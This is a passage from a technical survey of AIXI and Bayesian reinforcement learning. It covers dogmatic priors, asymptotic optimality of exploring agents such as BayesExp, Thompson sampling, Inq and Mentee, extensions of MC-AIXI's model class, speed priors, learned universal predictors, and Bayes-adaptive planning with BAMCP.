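While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so nothing it observes changes their relative weights. The environment $\nu$ keeps a posterior weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, and $\xi$ keeps the rest. On a scale where the highest possible value is 1, departing from $\pi$ is therefore worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ is worth what the usual mixture says it is worth. After any history $h$ in which the agent has always followed $\pi$, the action that $\pi$ recommends is thus the only optimal one whenever

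$$V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\pi$ always pulls a lever that gives a reward of 1/2, AIXI is 99% sure that pulling any other lever leads to permanent punishment. It therefore never pulls another lever, even though any reward after doing so would refute $\nu$. AIXI deviates from $\pi$ only if it comes to expect almost no reward from following it.

A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that does worse than guessing. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy $\pi$ that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 per cycle, whereas coin flips earn 1/2. A horizon of one cycle would prevent this loss, because once the agent has learned which bits $\pi$ gets wrong, it expects no reward from obeying on those bits and so has nothing to lose by deviating. Looking further ahead is usually an advantage, but here it keeps the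 agent obeying because it expects to lose later rewards if it deviates.

Pure prediction does not have this problem. Changing the universal machine changes the number of errors a Solomonoff predictor makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant, because the predictor's beliefs don't affect the data it receives, whereas an agent's beliefs do. Leike and Hutter conclude that no comparable theorem can hold for AIXI.

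A universal machine can produce a dogmatic prior and still pass a common test for being "natural", which is that it can run programs written for an ordinary machine with only a short translator. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs a translator of about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, which is seven bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The translator in the other direction has to describe $\pi$, but that takes few bits if $\pi$ is simple. Requiring short translators also only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

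A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. Its machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key and uses it to scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. All keys have equal weight, so under this prior the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward, and every policy is optimal. The machine is artificial, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer.

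These existence proofs do not show that an ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic AIXI, and dogmatic priors seem avoidable with some care. Orseau's result is harder to avoid because it covers every fixed prior.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

The dogmatic prior also undermines the Legg-Hutter intelligence score. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same universal machine that defines the score. If it uses a suitable dogmatic machine instead, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

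AIXI can also score badly if it stays the same and the machine that defines the score changes. Suppose the new machine gives weight $1-\varepsilon$ to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 for ever and every other first action leads to reward 1 for ever. AIXI then scores at most $\varepsilon$, while any policy that starts differently scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine makes it nearly the most intelligent policy. Balanced Pareto optimality depends on the choice of machine in the same way.

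Ordinary Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the machine, but every policy has it. Leike and Hutter prove this by showing that if a rival does better than $\pi$ in some environment, it does worse in another, so it does not dominate $\pi$. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. The second environment replays that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent chooses the same action as $\pi$ and 0 forever otherwise. This environment only has to store one history and one action, so it is computable even if $\pi$ is not.

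AIXI still learns to predict the value of its own policy. But Leike and Hutter find no optimality result for AIXI that is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine, and they call it a relative theory of intelligence.

### What an agent can achieve by continuing to explore

Asymptotic optimality is a natural alternative because it compares the agent with the best policy in the true environment. Whether an agent can achieve it depends on how far ahead the agent looks and whether it may act at random.

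Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, for any computable discount function. In the first environment of their example, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", since each one would lower its value by a fixed amount. A second environment is identical until then, but afterwards a sufficiently long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never makes such a run, so its value stays at 1/2 or less, while pressing "down" throughout would be worth at least 3/4.

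Weak asymptotic optimality is possible for some discount functions, but no deterministic policy, computable or not, achieves it for the weights $1/(k(k+1))$. Under these weights, an agent at cycle $t$ places half of its remaining weight on the next $t$ cycles. To rule out a reward that requires $t$ cycles of preparation, the agent would repeatedly have to explore for as many cycles as have already passed, which would lower even its average value.

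With geometric discounting, where the horizon stays the same length, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that does succeed in every deterministic computable environment. It keeps a list of environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. At cycle $k$ it also has a probability of $1/k$ of beginning a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log k$ cycles. These bursts add up to roughly 100 of the first million cycles.

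The agent changes its model only when a percept refutes it, and the true environment is on the list, so it eventually settles on one model. If that model still led to bad decisions too often, some burst would eventually follow the best policy for the true environment for a whole effective horizon and expose the error. No program can always find the first environment that fits, so the agent is not computable, which is consistent with the theorem about computable agents.

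Three later agents explore on the basis of their beliefs instead of at random, and they also handle environments with chance in them.

**BayesExp**, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. It switches to exploration when it expects to learn enough. The measure is information gain, the divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before a stretch of experience $h'$:

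$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid hh')\,\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

BayesExp spends a full effective horizon maximising information and ignoring reward whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which gradually falls to zero. The pessimist who gives the doubtful lever a 10% chance of being good expects 0.47 bits from one pull, so BayesExp would eventually pull it. It would also eventually test the threat in a dogmatic prior, because with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, finding out whether the threat is real yields about 0.08 bits. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so exploration becomes rarer. The agent is then weakly asymptotically optimal, provided its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

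The version of Thompson sampling analysed in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* follows each sampled environment's best policy for one effective horizon before sampling again. The posterior weight of the true environment does not fall to zero, so the agent keeps returning to that environment's best policy. The agent also samples false environments that predict higher reward, and following their policies produces evidence against them. The expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero, which is called asymptotic optimality in mean. This result holds for any countable class of environments that contains the true one.

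Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal because it commits to the environment it has sampled. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1/2 per cycle, and taking the other action twice in a row might lead to a higher reward, but only after some unknown date. The agent will keep sampling environments in which that date has passed. Each time, it takes the other action twice, even though the best move after the first step would in fact be to turn back. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value after that first step is at least 0.045 below the optimum, and this happens infinitely often.

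**Inq**, the agent of Cohen and colleagues, avoids such commitments. In each cycle, it considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each being the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain, including expeditions that it could have begun a few cycles ago. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\Big\},$$

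where $\eta$ is a constant, and otherwise acts Bayes-optimally. To complete a three-step expedition, it must choose that expedition three separate times, each with probability at most 1/36. This is slow, but the agent's value never drops sharply because of a long detour ahead. As the remaining information runs out, the probability of exploring goes to zero and the agent's predictions become accurate for every plan within its horizon. Inq is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal, provided that its horizon is bounded.

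| Agent | Use of chance | Sense of "optimal" | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | random bursts | weak | deterministic environments, geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | none in deciding when to explore | weak | horizon grows more slowly than age |
| Thompson sampling | one draw per effective horizon | in mean | countable class containing the truth |
| Inq | a fresh draw every cycle | strong | bounded horizon |

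The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to Inq. The theorem's second environment relies on a known point after which the agent makes no more long runs of "down", and Inq has no such point because it explores at random. BayesExp doesn't need randomness to decide when to explore, but it achieves only weak asymptotic optimality.

Optimality in mean requires the probability of costly mistakes to go to zero, while weak optimality requires their share of the time to go to zero. Neither property implies the other. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the 2016 proof shows only that it is optimal in mean and leaves open whether it is weakly optimal. They also state that a simple change to the earlier proof rules out strong optimality for computable agents that use random numbers, so a program can achieve Inq's guarantee only over a smaller class of environments.

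In experiments with approximate versions of the three belief-based agents, all three performed similarly on a ten-by-ten grid. On a twenty-by-twenty grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, which again lost performance by sampling rewards beyond its horizon.

### Exploration where mistakes are permanent

All these guarantees evaluate the agent from its current position, so they don't protect it in Heaven and Hell, a pair of environments Hutter described in 2000 in which the first action determines every later reward. Exploration doesn't help there, because the agent can only learn which environment it is in by taking that first action, which it can't undo.

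*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* shows that requiring asymptotic optimality is itself dangerous, even outside this special case. The result assumes that the true environment offers no heaven, meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Under that assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable plan of every finite length infinitely often from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

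The proof resembles the one about "up" and "down". If the agent carried out some plan only ten times, there would be a computable environment that matches the true one until the agent carries out the plan an eleventh time, and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent would never discover this reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment.

Some of those plans may be fatal. If a recurring plan destroys the agent with a probability of 1% per attempt, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is under 0.7%, and the number of attempts has no limit. So with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or reaches a position where it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach it. A slightly weaker theorem covers weakly optimal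 agents, and the conclusion applies to BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq even where a heaven exists.

One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing a great deal. AIXI may stop exploring for the same reason, and the paper considers this reasonable.

An agent with a dogmatic prior and an agent with a well-founded fear both believe that departing once from their current policy will probably ruin them, and neither can find out whether it is right without departing. BayesExp overcomes a dogmatic prior because it eventually takes risks that it believes are very likely to be disastrous. Leike and Hutter raise this risk-taking as an objection to weak asymptotic optimality. Aslanides likewise considers asymptotic optimality a poor measure in environments with traps.

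### What an approximation should aim for

If mistakes are reversible, an approximation can aim for low regret. Regret is the expected total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves that the regret per cycle goes to zero for any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, if the environment is recoverable and the discount function is suitable. An environment is recoverable if an agent that has acted badly so far can still obtain almost the full value by switching to the best policy.

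With geometric discounting, even a harmless maze can fail this condition, because a mouse far from the cheese is always worse off than one beside it, however long both have lived. If the horizon grows with age, for example in proportion to the square root of age, the disadvantage of starting farther away fades.

An agent with low regret in the long run can still lose a lot of reward at first. Suppose one lever is known to give a reward of 0.99, exactly one of 100 others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling the known lever and loses 0.01 per cycle forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one. It then needs about 5,000 cycles to recover the reward it lost, or more if it stays with each wrong lever for a whole horizon, so the Bayesian choice is better for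 an agent with a shorter lifetime.

Where mistakes are permanent, the agent needs a way to learn about danger without trying dangerous actions. The *Curiosity* paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which acts Bayes-optimally most of the time. Instead of exploring by itself, it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. If its horizon is bounded and its beliefs allow for the mentor's actual policy, its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero.

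The researchers tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its moves and earned more than the mentor, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward, because only its exploration is guaranteed to be as safe as the mentor.

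Approximating AIXI closely is therefore not enough as a design goal. Two AIXIs with different universal machines can act in opposite ways, and a program could approximate either of them perfectly. The designer has to choose a prior and check whether it discourages reversible tests that sacrifice little reward. MC-AIXI's prior does not assume in advance that such tests will be punished, because a leaf without data assigns equal probability to 0 and 1. The agent's short horizon is a greater obstacle to these tests than its prior.

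## What would changing the environment class involve?

Because ρUCT treats its model as a black box, a designer can replace MC-AIXI's context trees with a richer class of environments. Many richer classes would make the agent too slow to use, since the search queries the model thousands of times before every move.

### What the search needs from a model

In the cheese maze, 500 simulations of 8 cycles each require 4,000 sampled percepts per move, and the agent has to update its model on each percept before sampling the next. The time to update a context tree doesn't increase as the history grows, so Veness and colleagues consider it reasonable to run the agent for millions of cycles. The updates are also exact, so no approximation errors build up.

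The program must also be able to quickly undo the updates it makes during each simulation. If it instead rebuilt the context trees from the real history, then after 2,500 cycles in the cheese maze it would process more than two million nodes per simulation, or over a billion per move.

These requirements rule out some obvious improvements. Willems and his co-authors described three much larger classes of tree models in 1996, but the computing time for these grows exponentially with depth. If it doubled at each level, a depth of 96 would multiply it by about $8 \times 10^{28}$. The depth limit can be removed, but in the worst case each prediction then takes time proportional to the length of the history, so the agent slows down as the history grows.

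A large class also needs a prior that favours simple models. If a class contains $2^{1000}$ equally weighted models, the bound on total prediction error starts at 693 for each, including the simplest.

### Combining two mixtures

The easiest way to enlarge a class is to keep the old mixture $\xi_1$ and average it with a new one:

$$\xi = \alpha\,\xi_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\xi_2$$

The result is a mixture over both classes. It gives any history at least $\alpha$ times the probability that $\xi_1$ gives it, so its total logarithmic loss is at most $-\ln\alpha$ nats higher than that of $\xi_1$ (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With equal weights, this bound is 0.69 nats over the agent's entire life. If the better component has a weight of 0.01, the mixture's loss is at most 4.6 nats higher than that component's.

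The possible gain is much larger. For the delayed-bit rule with a delay of three cycles, the bound on errors over 10,000 cycles was 2,586 with ordinary suffix trees. If the new mixture contained a suitable four-leaf model, which has a bound of 23, the bound for the combination would be below 24.

It may also be better to use one component for some percept bits and the other for the rest, for example if one predicts observations well and the other predicts rewards well. An average of complete models can't do this, but the designer can combine the components separately for each bit. In the cheese maze, which has nine percept bits, the total log loss is then at most 6.2 nats higher than with the best component for each bit.

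The main drawback of combining mixtures is the extra computing time. Combining ten with equal weights adds at most 2.3 nats to the total prediction loss, compared with using the best one alone. But if all ten are equally slow, the agent needs ten times as long for each real or simulated percept, so with a fixed time per move it can run only a tenth as many simulations. The program could avoid some of this work by drawing one mixture at the start of each simulation and using it up to the horizon, which leaves the probabilities of the simulated percepts unchanged. It would still have to update all ten after every real percept.

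The error bound holds in full, but it improves only for environments that at least one component can predict, so someone still has to find a good second class.

### Trees that ask other questions

A suffix tree branches first on whether the latest bit is a 1, then on whether the one before it is, and so on. Veness and colleagues point out that the same algorithm works if the tree branches on any yes-or-no questions about the history, which logicians call predicates. A tree for the cheese maze could branch on whether the mouse has hit a wall in the last five cycles. Every history still leads to exactly one leaf, so the computer can sum over all the trees as quickly as before, apart from the time it takes to evaluate the predicates.

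For the delayed-bit rule, the tree can split on whether the bit shown three cycles ago was a 1 and on the current action. These two splits separate the four cases that matter, so the tree needs four leaves instead of 1,024. With a single test of whether the action matches that bit, two leaves would be enough.

The order of the questions also matters. A context tree uses the same question at every node of a given level, so it can reach the tenth question only by splitting on the nine before it. If the useful question comes tenth, the tree again needs 1,024 leaves. This is the problem with an ordinary context tree, which already splits on the right bit but at too deep a level.

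There are $2^{1024}$ different yes-or-no questions about the last ten bits alone, which is too many to try, so a person or a program has to choose a short list.

### Choosing a summary of the history

Hutter proposed a way to automate the choice in 2009. His framework, feature reinforcement learning or ΦMDP, looks for a map $\phi$ that reduces every history to one of a small number of states. A good map keeps what the agent needs to predict its rewards, and produces states that behave like those of a Markov decision process, so that standard methods can plan with them. As Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, explain, Hutter ranks the candidate maps by the length of a code:

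$$\text{Cost}(\phi) = \mathrm{CL}(\text{states} \mid \text{actions}) + \mathrm{CL}(\text{rewards} \mid \text{states, actions}) + \mathrm{CL}(\phi)$$

Here $\mathrm{CL}$ is the number of bits needed to encode something. If a map discards too much, the rewards take many bits to encode, and if it keeps too much, the states do. The last term favours simple maps.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues object that the first term has nothing to do with reward, which can lead to odd choices. Suppose, for example, that the agent has been acting at random in the delayed-bit environment. A map that keeps the last three bits shown makes every reward predictable, but each new state contains a fresh random bit, which takes one bit per cycle to encode. A map that keeps nothing has no states to encode, but the rewards then look random and also take one bit per cycle to encode. The two maps tie on the first two terms,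 apart from the bits needed to learn the probabilities, and the second map is chosen because it is simpler. An agent that used it would earn 1/2 per cycle instead of 1.

ΦMDP keeps AIXI's preference for simplicity but drops the mixture. The agent acts on the single map that currently has the lowest cost, so neither the error bound for mixtures nor Bayes-optimality applies to it. It also has to search an enormous set of maps, with no guarantee of finding the best one.

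### Questions written in logic

Yang-Zhao and colleagues restored the mixture. Their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, draws its questions from a formal logic that can express complicated facts about a history. It then runs context tree weighting on the answers and plans with ρUCT. They dropped the first term from Hutter's criterion, so the questions only have to help predict reward.

A long list of questions would make the trees too deep, so a selection procedure first shortens it. For each possible reward, the procedure marks the combinations of answers and actions after which that reward is comparatively likely. It then discards any question whose answer never affects whether a combination is marked. Since the result depends on the order of the questions, the procedure repeats these steps on many small random subsets and keeps the questions that are retained most often.

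The main test was controlling an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts. In each cycle, the agent could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the people, or quarantine some of them, starting with those most central to the network. It lost reward for every positive test and for the measures it took, and gained 2 per person if it ended the epidemic. Each person tested positive, tested negative or went untested, so each observation contained up to about 1,800 bits. An ordinary suffix tree would have to split on all of these bits to reach the previous cycle.

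The researchers generated 1,489 questions, most of them about infection rates and the agent's recent actions. With weak vaccines, the agent learned to quarantine almost constantly, which ended the epidemic quickly. With strong vaccines, it vaccinated almost constantly and quarantined only at certain moments. U-Tree and a similar method called PARSS-DT did not improve with the same questions.

The choice of questions was decisive. When the researchers replaced their selection procedure with a standard one, the random forest, the same agent got worse instead of improving. Their own procedure also kept some arbitrary questions about past sequences of actions. This may be partly because it drew 500 subsets of eight questions in these runs, so each question came up fewer than three times on average.

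Even with the full list of 1,489 questions, the agent kept vaccinating people who had already been vaccinated twice, although a third vaccination has no effect. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that the questions didn't contain enough information to isolate this fact, so more experience would not have helped.

Selecting questions by immediate reward can also miss useful ones. A mouse two steps from the cheese gets no reward on its next move, whatever it does, so a question that identifies this position may look useless even though the mouse may need the answer to choose the right turn.

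The agent's reward predictions converge quickly if the questions it uses can express the true environment. AIXI's corresponding guarantee requires only that the environment be computable. In return for the narrower guarantee, the agent has few enough states to store its search results permanently, which MC-AIXI can't do.

### Adding models during operation

Φ-AIXI-CTW selects its questions once, at the start. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter removed this restriction in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* by letting a human expert give the agent new models while it runs. Each model is a complete mixture of trees over its own set of questions. The agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, weights the models by how well they have predicted its rewards.

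A new model has no record of predictions, so the agent needs a rule for setting its starting weight. DynamicHedgeAIXI gives it the weight $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the agent's own total logarithmic loss so far, as if the model had always predicted as well as the agent. As long as no model has left, this equals the average weight of the existing models, so a tenth model enters with a tenth of the total. In a simpler version, HedgeAIXI, a new model gets the weight of the model it replaces, which is always the one with the lowest weight. If that weight is a billionth of the total, the new model's logarithmic loss after it enters has to be about 21 nats lower than that of the other models before it has much influence.

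The theorem compares the agent with a sequence of the models available to it. Let $V_\xi$ be the agent's estimate of value and $V_{\mu_t}$ the estimate of the model that the sequence uses at cycle $t$. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[(V_\xi - V_{\mu_t})^2\big] \;\le\; 4\,k\,H^3\,r_{\max}^2\,\log|\bar{\mathcal M}|,$$

where $k$ is the number of times the sequence switches to a newly arrived model, $H$ is the horizon, $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward and $\bar{\mathcal M}$ is the set of all models that the agent has ever received. For 20 models, five switches, a horizon of 4 and rewards of at most 1, the total is at most about 3,800. Over 100,000 cycles, that allows a typical error of about 0.2.

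The expectation is over histories that the sequence of models would generate, so the guarantee no longer concerns the true environment. If every model the expert supplies is poor, the agent can satisfy the bound and still act badly.

The experiments simulated the expert. Every 4,000 steps, the program replaced the lowest-weighted model with a new one trained on the preceding 4,000 steps. At first, 5% of a new model's questions came from a list of informative ones, and that share rose by five percentage points with each replacement. In the epidemic and in a small taxi problem, DynamicHedgeAIXI did far better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT and improved faster than HedgeAIXI. In rock-paper-scissors, where two questions are enough, U-Tree learned more steadily than DynamicHedgeAIXI, probably because each new model temporarily took weight away from models that already worked. The paper lists "a huge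 burden of learning" on the expert as a key limitation and suggests generating questions semi-automatically.

Scoring models only on reward avoids the objective mismatch described earlier, in which a model gained weight by predicting irrelevant observations. But it can also make the agent ignore decisive evidence. In the earlier two-door example, the good door gives a reward of 10, the bad door −100 and requesting a report −1. Suppose two fixed models have equal weight but differ on which door is good. For each model, the agent calculates an action's value as if it would follow that model's own policy afterwards, so both models predict 10 per cycle from the next cycle onwards. Opening either door now has an expected reward of −45, so the agent requests a report. The report contradicts one of the models, but both correctly predicted the reward of −1, so their weights don't change. The agent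 therefore requests another report in the next cycle. A Bayesian agent that also scored the models on observations would open the right door after the first report.

### Penalising slow programs

Another approach keeps all programs as candidates but gives less weight to slow ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a "speed prior" in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant:

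$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum is over programs $p$ that print the string $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A program that takes a million steps therefore counts as if it were about 20 bits longer. Strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a total probability of at most $1/t$.

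Suppose the true program takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ symbols. Its weight falls as $1/n^2$, so the penalty in the error bound grows as $2\ln n$, which is only about 28 after a million symbols. Filan and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for every environment that a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. If the environment is deterministic, the number of wrong predictions grows at most logarithmically, whereas with Solomonoff's prior it would stay below a constant.

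The table compares the two speed priors.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Filan and colleagues' prior |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program with $\ell$ bits and $t$ steps | about $2^{-2\ell}/t$ | $2^{-\ell}/t$ |
| Environments covered by the error bounds | deterministic, polynomial-time | polynomial-time, including those with chance |
| Computing time in general | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Computing time on a sequence that a polynomial-time program prints | polynomial | exponential |

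Both priors are computable, unlike AIXI's, and they cover a wide range of environments, including the delayed-bit rule with any delay. But neither is computable in polynomial time in general, and a planner would have to recompute the predictions at every simulated step. The results also cover only passive prediction of a sequence, not an agent that chooses actions.

### Networks trained on random programs

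A neural network can do most of the computing in advance. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran many random programs, with limits on length, running time and output, and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has read.

A network that minimises its average logarithmic loss on such data has to behave like a Bayesian mixture. Its best prediction from the beginning of a sequence is the average of the predictions of all programs that could have printed that beginning, weighted by how often each program occurs in training. As the limits on the programs rise, this average approaches Solomonoff's. The proof assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions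 unrealistic.

The programs also don't have to come from fair coin flips. The prior provably stays universal under almost any computable way of generating them, provided that every program gets some probability. This matters in practice because most random programs do nothing interesting. A better generator raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

One experiment tested the networks on data from random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting is the optimal predictor. The largest Transformer and LSTM networks predicted as well as context tree weighting on 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols. Larger networks were also better at predicting the output of random programs, and large Transformers trained on that output did well on other tasks.

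A trained network would suit ρUCT in some respects. It can sample one symbol at a time, and the program can undo an imagined future by deleting the sampled symbols from the network's input, since the parameters never changed. But an agent's network would need different training data, generated by programs that respond to actions.

The network gives up exactness, and this can be more serious than a low average loss suggests. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor $\rho$ whose expected loss over a whole sequence is at most $\eta$ bits above that of the exact mixture. In an environment $\mu$ with prior weight $w(\mu)$, its total squared error is at most about

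$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w(\mu)} + \frac{\eta}{w(\mu)}\right).$$

For an environment with a weight of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, the exact mixture has a total error of at most 14. A predictor that is only 0.01 bits worse on average could have an error of up to about 11,500.

Li and Teng show that errors of this order can occur. Suppose an opening string has a probability of $2^{-20}$ under the mixture, but one environment always begins with it. A predictor could guess at random for the 10,000 symbols after that opening and add less than 0.01 bits to its average loss, because training sequences almost never begin that way. In that environment, its squared error would be about 5,000.

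If the environment is drawn at random from the prior, the expected excess error is only proportional to $\eta$, so the same predictor can do very well on a broad benchmark. Training more often on a rare environment also helps. If its share of training rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the term $\eta/w(\mu)$ falls from about 10,000 to about 10. However, this requires knowing in advance that the environment matters.

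These results are about predictors that don't act. An agent may be more exposed to rare errors because it searches for the action with the highest estimated reward, and an action could look best because of a mistaken prediction about an unusual future.

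## How can a planner take account of what it will learn?

A planner can take account of future learning by treating the agent's knowledge as part of the state it plans in. Pulling an unfamiliar lever for the first time then changes the agent's state, even if only its knowledge changes. The planner can predict this effect because the agent's model gives the probability of each result and Bayes' rule gives the beliefs that follow. The best plan for this enlarged problem is Bayes-optimal.

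Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba formulated this idea in 1959. When the unknown environment is a Markov decision process, researchers call the enlarged problem a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

### The size of the enlarged problem

A planner can represent the agent's knowledge in the state as either the whole history or the posterior. With two levers that each give a reward of 0 or 1, each pull has four possible combinations of lever and reward, so there are about 1.1 trillion histories of 20 pulls. The posterior depends only on how many times each lever has given a 1 and a 0, so there are 1,771 cases. For independent levers, the Gittins index is an exact shortcut. It gives each lever a score based on that lever's own record, and the agent pulls the lever with the highest score.

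Using the posterior helps less in richer environments. An environment with ten states and four actions has 400 possible transitions to count instead of four results, and two histories lead to the same posterior only if all the counts match, so the number of cases still grows very quickly with the horizon.

Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, calculate the cost of exact planning if the agent considers $N$ candidate environments and rounds its beliefs to a grid of $B$ possible posteriors. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a horizon of $H$, the time is of the order

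$$(S \cdot B)\cdot A \cdot S \cdot N \cdot H.$$

Rounding fixes the number of possible posteriors, so computation time grows only in proportion to the horizon, but that number can be huge. If the agent rounds probabilities to the nearest hundredth, three candidate environments give 5,151 possible posteriors and ten give about 4 trillion.

Arumugam and Singh propose two ways to reduce this computation. The first uses what they call the information horizon, the number of steps the agent needs, in the worst case, to identify its environment. After that, ordinary planning for a known environment is enough. If every first action reveals the environment, for example, the agent has to plan with changing beliefs for only one step. The second merges similar posteriors into one, which makes planning faster but less accurate.

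### Sampling one environment per simulation

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, avoided listing the posteriors at all. Their method, Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), is a tree search like ρUCT, but it doesn't update the agent's beliefs during a simulation. Each simulation works as follows:

1. The program draws one environment from the posterior given the agent's real history.
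2. Starting from the present, it chooses actions with the UCT rule, using the counts and average rewards stored for the current imagined history.
3. The sampled environment produces the result of each action, and the search moves to the node for the longer history.
4. When the search reaches a new history, it adds a node and continues with a rollout in the same environment.
5. It updates the statistics of every node on the path and discards the environment.

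Drawing an environment only at the start of a simulation is called root sampling. It originated in POMCP, an earlier search method for environments with hidden states.

Such a search can plan to learn, even though each simulation treats one environment as certain, because the nodes store results by history and many environments contribute to the same node. Suppose a lever gives a reward with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely. Of 1,000 simulations that begin by pulling it, about 500 use each environment. About 450 of the first group and 50 of the second receive a reward, so 90% of the simulations that reach the node "one pull, one reward" use the better environment, which matches the posterior that Bayes' rule gives after one reward. If all 500 simulations at this node pull the lever again, about 405 + 5 of them receive another reward. This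 is 82%, the same probability that an agent with updated beliefs would assign.

The general proof repeats this argument one step at a time. If a share $w(\nu \mid h)$ of the simulations at history $h$ use environment $\nu$, then after action $a$ and percept $e$ the share is

$$w(\nu \mid hae) = \frac{w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid ha)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu' \mid h)\,\nu'(e \mid ha)},$$

which is Bayes' rule. Root sampling therefore produces each future with the same probability as updating beliefs at every node. Guez and colleagues combine this with the earlier convergence proof for UCT to show that BAMCP's estimates approach the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows, up to a chosen precision.

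The proof requires that the choice of action depend on the imagined history and not on the sampled environment. In the earlier example of two doors and a report, a search that broke this rule would open the good door in every simulation, so buying the report would not increase its estimated reward.

### What BAMCP achieved

In 2012, Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with other Bayesian planners on four standard problems, with at most 0.25 to 1.5 seconds of planning per step. The table gives total rewards and confidence intervals for BAMCP and the best rival they ran under the same time limit. SBOSS merges several sampled environments optimistically, and BEB plans on the average environment with a bonus for rarely tried actions.

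| Problem | Steps | BAMCP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop, 9 states | 1,000 | 387.6 ± 1.5 | 386 ± 0 (BEB) |
| 5-by-5 grid | 1,000 | 72.9 ± 3 | 67.5 ± 3 (BEB) |
| 10-by-10 grid | 2,000 | 32.7 ± 3 | 21.8 ± 2 (SBOSS) |
| Maze with flags, 264 states | 20,000 | 965.2 ± 73 | 671.3 ± 126 (SBOSS) |

BAMCP's advantage over its rivals was negligible in the double loop but large in the bigger grid and the maze. An older method had a published score of 818 in the maze, but no reported planning time. BAMCP also used the same exploration constant for every problem, while its rivals needed different settings for each.

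BAMCP was fast partly because it sampled only the parts of an environment that a simulation visited. If the transitions from different states are independent, the planner need not sample those of a distant room until the simulated agent gets there. In the maze, this lazy sampling made planning 35 times as fast.

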